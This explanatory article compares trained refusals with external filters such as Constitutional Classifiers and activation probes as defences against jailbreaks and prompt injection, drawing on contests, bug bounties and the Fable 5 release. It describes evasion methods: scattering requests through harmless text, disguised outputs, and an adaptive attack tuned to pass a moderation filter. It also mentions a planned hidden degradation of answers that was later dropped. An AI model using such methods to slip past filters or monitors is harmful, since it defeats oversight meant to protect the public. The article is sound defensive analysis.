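| Gray Swan's public contest of autumn 2026 | Models with their guardrails on |

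Suppose 0.1% of attacks on a commercial service get through. The model might comply with 2% of attacks and the filter miss 5% of those, or the model might comply with half and the filter miss only 0.2% of those. Both combinations give 0.1%, so testers cannot tell from that rate whether training provided most of the protection or almost none of it.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol without filters refused only 5.8% of a set of jailbreaks on high-risk biology. Those jailbreaks came from attackers trained to break OpenAI's models, so the two tests are not equally hard. Still, the gap is so large that filters probably account for much of FAR.AI's result. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defences.

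A service's failures are more informative about training than its successes. An attack that gets harmful help from a whole service has normally beaten the model as well as the filters, so the universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 reveal a weakness in the model. One exception is a service that passes flagged requests to a different model. Anthropic's service does this for some requests to Fable 5, so a harmful answer might come from the older model that receives them.

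In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked without any changes. But a model's failure to resist a known attack is stronger evidence of its developer's priorities than of the limits of training.

The AI4I results are harder to interpret because some filters may have been active. Franco writes that the study does not model the safeguards of production systems, but the requests went to Anthropic's models through a hosted service. Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of attempts, which Franco treats as the model declining to engage. However, a trained refusal normally contains words, while a blocked response may contain none. If filters caused many of the empty responses, they account for part of Fable 5's lead.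 Filters could also explain the low rates on cybersecurity for both Fable models, because Anthropic has filters aimed at cyberattacks. The difference under persuasion is harder to attribute to filters, because it remains when the empty responses are excluded.

The 2025 injection contest gives the clearest view of trained-in robustness in commercial models. With the filters off, the most vulnerable model failed 17 times as often as the most robust one. General ability did not explain the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more for robustness than its ability. They cannot say which part of the training helped, because developers publish few details. They also argue for defences outside the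 model, since even the most robust model failed in a third of the scenarios.

Later contests may not show whether models have improved since then. Gray Swan repeated the injection contest several times in 2026, according to the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That October, Gray Swan opened a larger contest, with $300,000 in prizes, against agents as companies deploy them. Its chief executive told Kahn that every model on the public platform now has guardrails, while some private tests use models without them. If attackers succeed less often in the new contest, the cause could be better training, better filters or both.

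Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), a safety index launched in December, separates refusals by the model from refusals by the service around it. But when a filter stops a request first, testers can't tell whether the model would have refused it unless they send the same attack again with the filters off.

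## Trained refusals and filters compared

Anthropic has tested one model against the same attacks with and without its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the filters, and Claude Fable 5 now uses later versions. Like Constitutional AI, the method starts from written principles, but it uses them to train separate classifiers instead of the model that answers the user.

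### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The constitution lists kinds of content to allow and kinds to block. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is on the allowed side, and acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals is on the other. Spelling out what is allowed helps to limit false alarms. The developer then builds the filters in four steps:

1. A model without safety training writes requests that cover the whole constitution, along with harmful and harmless responses to them.
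2. Automated tools translate and reword these examples and add known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifiers learn to recognise disguised content.
3. A model without safety training also writes new attacks from descriptions of known methods, and the developer adds large pools of ordinary harmless text.
4. The developer fine-tunes two language models on the results, one to screen inputs and one to screen outputs.

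The output classifier has to work while the response is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token $t$, it estimates the probability $p_t$ that the complete response will be harmful, and the system stops the response if this estimate passes a threshold. Because the system can't take back a decision to stop, training gradually replaces each estimate with the highest one so far:

$$\hat p_t=(1-\omega)\,p_t+\omega\max_{s\le t}p_s$$

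The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. Suppose the estimates for a harmless response are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. At $\omega=0$, the last token counts as 0.2, which is nearly right. At $\omega=1$, it counts as 0.8, so training penalizes the classifier again for its earlier false alarm, and the classifier learns to raise its estimate only on good evidence.

### One model with and without filters

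The main test used classifiers built from the small Claude 3.5 Haiku as filters for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues combined jailbreak techniques into thousands of attacks on ten requests about chemical weapons. They kept only attacks that worked on a model without safety training, and tested the filters on 5,681 that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data. Sonnet's own refusals stopped 14% of these attacks, and the other 86% succeeded. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 4.4% succeeded with the filters on. The filters missed about 5% of the attacks that had beaten the trained refusals.

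These filters raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The filters also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

A second comparison used a random sample of prompts that people had written while trying to break an earlier prototype:

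| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---:|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because the attackers often reworded their questions until they no longer asked for anything very dangerous. The prototype's filters were also too strict for a product, since they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

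Both comparisons make training look weak, but they measure only the safety training one model had received by 2024. OpenAI's later jailbreak training for GPT-6 Astra reduced failures on high-risk biology by about as much as the filters did for Claude. The attacks were different, so the results don't show which defence is stronger.

About 183 active participants also attacked the prototype directly, spending an estimated 4,700 hours on it for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained an attack that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. Anthropic later disclosed that a bug bounty on the first-generation system had produced one universal jailbreak.

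Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that an attack that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Their most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If each step had an independent 60% chance of a full answer, an attacker would get full answers to all ten steps of a project only 0.6% of the time. Real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult, and Sharma and colleagues offer this probability model only as an illustration. An expert who needs help with only one step doesn't need a universal jailbreak.

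### A two-stage filter

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed in the first version. Attackers could get a harmful request past the input filter by scattering it through a longer, harmless text. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that the harm was clear only when read with the prompt, which the output filter did not receive.

Such disguises make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this kind. A filter therefore has some benefit even when attackers evade it, which an attack success rate doesn't measure. The difference between the two scores suggests that this benefit may be smaller against better disguises.

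Anthropic's researchers replaced the separate filters with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the response together with the prompt. This took more compute, so they split the work between two stages. The first stage uses little compute and checks all traffic, passing suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second stage. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it never blocks anything by itself.

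In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the model's activations. Training one for this purpose is harder than it sounds, since the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them may turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe to give that shared paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful. The researchers instead weighted the loss at each token by

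$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s}e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and a positive score indicates harm. With $\tau=1$, a token that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The probe can then score the opening paragraph as harmless without a penalty, and training concentrates on the tokens it scores highest.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

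$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier helps because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's than a second external classifier's scores did. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone. The researchers used the test data to choose the best weights for each pair, which slightly overstates how well the combinations work.

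The table shows how people fared against each version. An attack counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Filter | Serious attacks found | Attackers' queries | Cost, relative to first version | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First version | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
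| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves compute. Anthropic estimates that it uses about 1% as much as running the model. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker. If it were no more robust than the first system, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 serious attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in roughly 1,700 hours of attempts. But no bounty participant had found one for the two-stage system without the probe either, and experts outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

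Anthropic also describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. The 87% figure comes from comparing 0.05% with the 0.38-point increase reported in 2025. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third.

### Filters tested against existing jailbreaks

Filters from several developers did well in a larger comparison. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran ten published attacks on seven models and checked the prompts and responses with six filters. Nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter. TAP, for example, succeeded 98% of the time against the open model Mistral 7B, but only 28% of its attempts got past OpenAI's moderation filter, 8% got past Llama Guard and 1% got past OpenAI's o3 model used as a filter. Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated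 the practical success of jailbreaks by testing models without filters.

The phrase "at least one filter" hides a problem, because PromptGuard flagged every harmless prompt in the test as well. The next table shows how the filters did on plainly worded prompts, where each harmful request had a harmless counterpart on the same topic:

| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per sample |
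|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 |

The paper's text gives the times in milliseconds, but seconds are more plausible for a reasoning model like o3. The main finding doesn't depend on PromptGuard, since o3 also caught almost every attack. But a developer has to choose filters before knowing which attacks will come, and running all six would have blocked every harmless prompt.

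Most of the attacks were also not designed to evade the filters. In a small additional experiment, Xin and colleagues changed TAP so that it kept searching until its result also got past OpenAI's moderation filter. Its success rate against the guarded model rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, not far below the 97.6% it achieved with no filter. The average number of search steps rose from 2.0 to 3.4. Xin and colleagues take this as evidence that filters make jailbreaking take more effort, which is true, but the extra effort here was small. Adaptive attackers also beat the detectors in Nasr and colleagues' tests, so a low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that a filter is robust, just as it is for a trained model.

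### Two releases of one model

In June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights in two forms. Fable 5 is available to the public, with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building frontier AI models. When a filter is triggered, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Mythos 5 has the relevant filters removed and is available only to vetted partners.

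The cybersecurity results show how much the filters limit Fable 5. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, earning up to 16 points for each. Anthropic reports an average of 10.75 points for Mythos 5 and 5.56 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, so its results on such tasks are close to those of Opus 4.8. In separate tests, Anthropic had the filters block requests instead of rerouting them, and Fable 5 made no progress.

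The filters took an average of 27 turns to fire on ExploitBench, where a run could last 300 turns. Exploit development often looks like ordinary programming at first, so a filter that fired on the first turn would probably also block many programmers doing legitimate work.

None of these runs included an attempt to evade the filters. When an external partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques, Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

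The comparison also doesn't show how well training could have blocked the requests that the filters block. Anthropic wants its partners to use Mythos 5 for finding and exploiting software flaws, so it had a reason not to train the shared weights to refuse such work. The difference between the two releases therefore measures what filters add when developers have deliberately left an ability available in training.

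One practical advantage of filters is that a developer can switch them off for particular customers. A test of a company's defences and a real break-in can involve the same requests, and Anthropic points out that they differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Training can achieve something similar, as OpenAI did when it taught GPT-6 Astra two refusal boundaries. But the model then has to apply the right boundary under attack, whereas no prompt can change a filter's setting because it is outside the conversation.

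### What the filters blocked by mistake

At launch, Fable 5's filters fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. That rate is far higher than the 0.05% of requests that the two-stage filter flagged on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though a session can contain many requests. The main reason for the difference is that Fable 5's filters blocked almost all questions about biology, while the earlier ones targeted a narrow range of weapons-related content.

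Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (2026) reports, for example, that the question "What is protein?" was enough to send a user to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate the model, and that the fallback rate on the programming benchmark ProgramBench was 100%.

Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it refined the biology filter, but chose to release it for other uses first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the refinement, which arrived on August 7. The company rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results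 or explain symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research.

Such a large drop suggests that most of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish how many such requests it missed, so the update may have reduced protection somewhat.

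Trained refusals cause the same problem, slightly in GPT-6 Astra and severely in small models trained with methods such as MixAT. The two defences differ more in what happens after a mistake. A filter can pass the request to a weaker model, whose answer will often be good enough, while a trained model can withhold only the dangerous part of an answer, as in safe completions.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

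A dispute over a jailbreak took Fable 5 off the market three days after its release. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

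ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Anthropic complied but disputed the decision, calling the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic argues that the attack had reached only probably harmless requests, which the filters block as a safety margin. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

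Anthropic made the repair in the filters, describing a new classifier but no change to Fable 5's own weights. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Blocked requests still went to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's tests are right, the new classifier did little to keep this particular information from an attacker. It was useful because it restored the boundary between Fable 5 and its more advanced abilities, but it also raised more false alarms during routine coding.

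### Speed and cost of repairs

Filters aren't always quicker to fix than models. The biology update took about two months, far longer than the new cybersecurity classifier or OpenAI's repair of GPT-6.2 before its release. But changing the weights of a model already in use can alter any of its behaviour, so the developer has to test the model again. When Anthropic retrains a classifier, the main model doesn't change, and the worst likely outcome is a filter that blocks too much or too little.

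The two kinds of repair can also work together. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes using harmful outputs found through monitoring to update the reward models used in later training. A filter can block an attack until the next model is trained to resist it.

Training can take a lot of compute once, as it did with GPT-Red, but the resulting robustness needs no second system when someone uses the model. Filters add compute to every request. The newer filter design adds 1%, compared with 23.7% for the older one, which removes most of training's advantage in compute per request. However, its probe has to be retrained for each new model because it depends on that model's activations.

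### Where each defence applies

A filter protects only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters were not running on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that this raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and it now thinks other unknown gaps are more likely than it did before. In the 2025 red-teaming exercise, a smaller mistake let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had fired. One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from this error.

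The case for training is clearest for open models, because their users can leave out a filter. But users who have the weights can also remove trained refusals, for example by fine-tuning, and some of the co-training experiments used a model with its refusals removed as the attacker. Training therefore deters casual misuse of open models better than a filter can, but it does not deter someone prepared to alter the weights.

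When a model runs only on the developer's servers, an attacker needs one input that both gets a harmful answer from the model and passes the filter. The fewer weaknesses the model and filter share, the harder this is, though the attacker can search for inputs that exploit the shared ones.

Supporters of training can reply that a model understands a conversation better than a small classifier does. The model has the full context, including files, tool results and its own reasoning, and can decode anything it can answer. The first Constitutional Classifiers showed how much a filter can miss when it reads only half of an exchange. Classifiers that read the whole exchange have since closed much of this gap, but they are usually smaller than the model they guard, and theory suggests that this difference in computing power can matter.

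### Designs between a filter and a trained refusal

Activation probes let a filter use the model's internal representation of a conversation. Anthropic argues that this makes them harder to fool, because an attacker can more easily manipulate what a model writes than how it represents the content. The results above are consistent with that, although the human attackers could work only through prompts. An attacker with a copy of the weights could use gradients to search for activations that look harmless, much as embedding attacks defeated circuit breakers. A developer who used a probe's score as a training reward might accidentally cause a similar problem, since the model could learn to produce harmful text with activations that the probe doesn't detect.

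In self-assessment, the system gives the model a new prompt to judge whether its own draft answer is harmful, and blocks the draft if the model says it is. This requires no new training, and the model may judge a finished answer more accurately than a disguised request. Self-assessment is a filter by the definition used here, because the decision comes from a separate step. If a reasoning model learns to make the same check in its chain of thought before it answers, as in deliberative alignment, the check is part of its trained behaviour.

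Sharma and colleagues tested something close to self-assessment by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to screen the traffic of a newer version of the same model, with plain instructions, with a chain of thought, or with 32 examples. Fine-tuned classifiers built from a smaller model let fewer attacks through than any of these, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run. When used as a filter, o3 had excellent detection, but it was also expensive and raised many false alarms. Self-assessment can also fail for the same reason as the original refusal. If the draft contains text that misleads the model about the draft's purpose, the model may be misled again when it reads it.

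Fable 5 briefly had an unusual hybrid safeguard for requests about developing frontier AI models. Anthropic at first planned to make the model's answers to these requests worse without telling the user, instead of refusing or switching to another model. Willison (2026) quotes the methods Anthropic listed, which included changing the prompt, adjusting the model's activations and making small changes to its weights. As with a filter, a classifier would decide when to intervene, but the intervention would change the model's own behaviour. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After critics objected that users could no longer trust the model's answers, the company replaced the hidden measure with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Training could create the same problem if it rewarded a model for giving poor answers to some requests instead of openly declining them.

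### Limiting what an injected agent can do

Developers can also limit the damage from prompt injection without training or classifiers, by restricting what the agent can do. An assistant that summarises email doesn't need permission to send it, and without that permission a planted instruction to forward a password would have no effect. If the assistant does need to send email, the software can ask the user to confirm each new recipient.

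A stricter design splits the agent into two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan, such as "find the invoice from the plumber and pay the amount it states". The other reads the emails and returns the amount, but has no tools and can't change the plan. Ordinary software carries out the steps and tracks which values came from untrusted text. An injected instruction to delete the user's files fails even if the second model tries to follow it, because the plan contains no such step.

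This design offers a guarantee that neither a classifier nor a trained model can, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. But the guarantee covers actions, not the truth of the information. A planted sentence could still make the second model report the wrong amount, and the software would pay it unless another rule set a limit. In OpenAI's apartment example, the damage is a biased recommendation, which requires no forbidden action. The design also makes agents less useful for tasks where the next step depends on what they read, such as fixing a program by following its error messages.

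Restrictions of this kind do almost nothing against jailbreaks that ask for dangerous information, because the harmful output is the text itself. To stop these jailbreaks, a developer still has to rely on the model to refuse or on a filter to block the answer.
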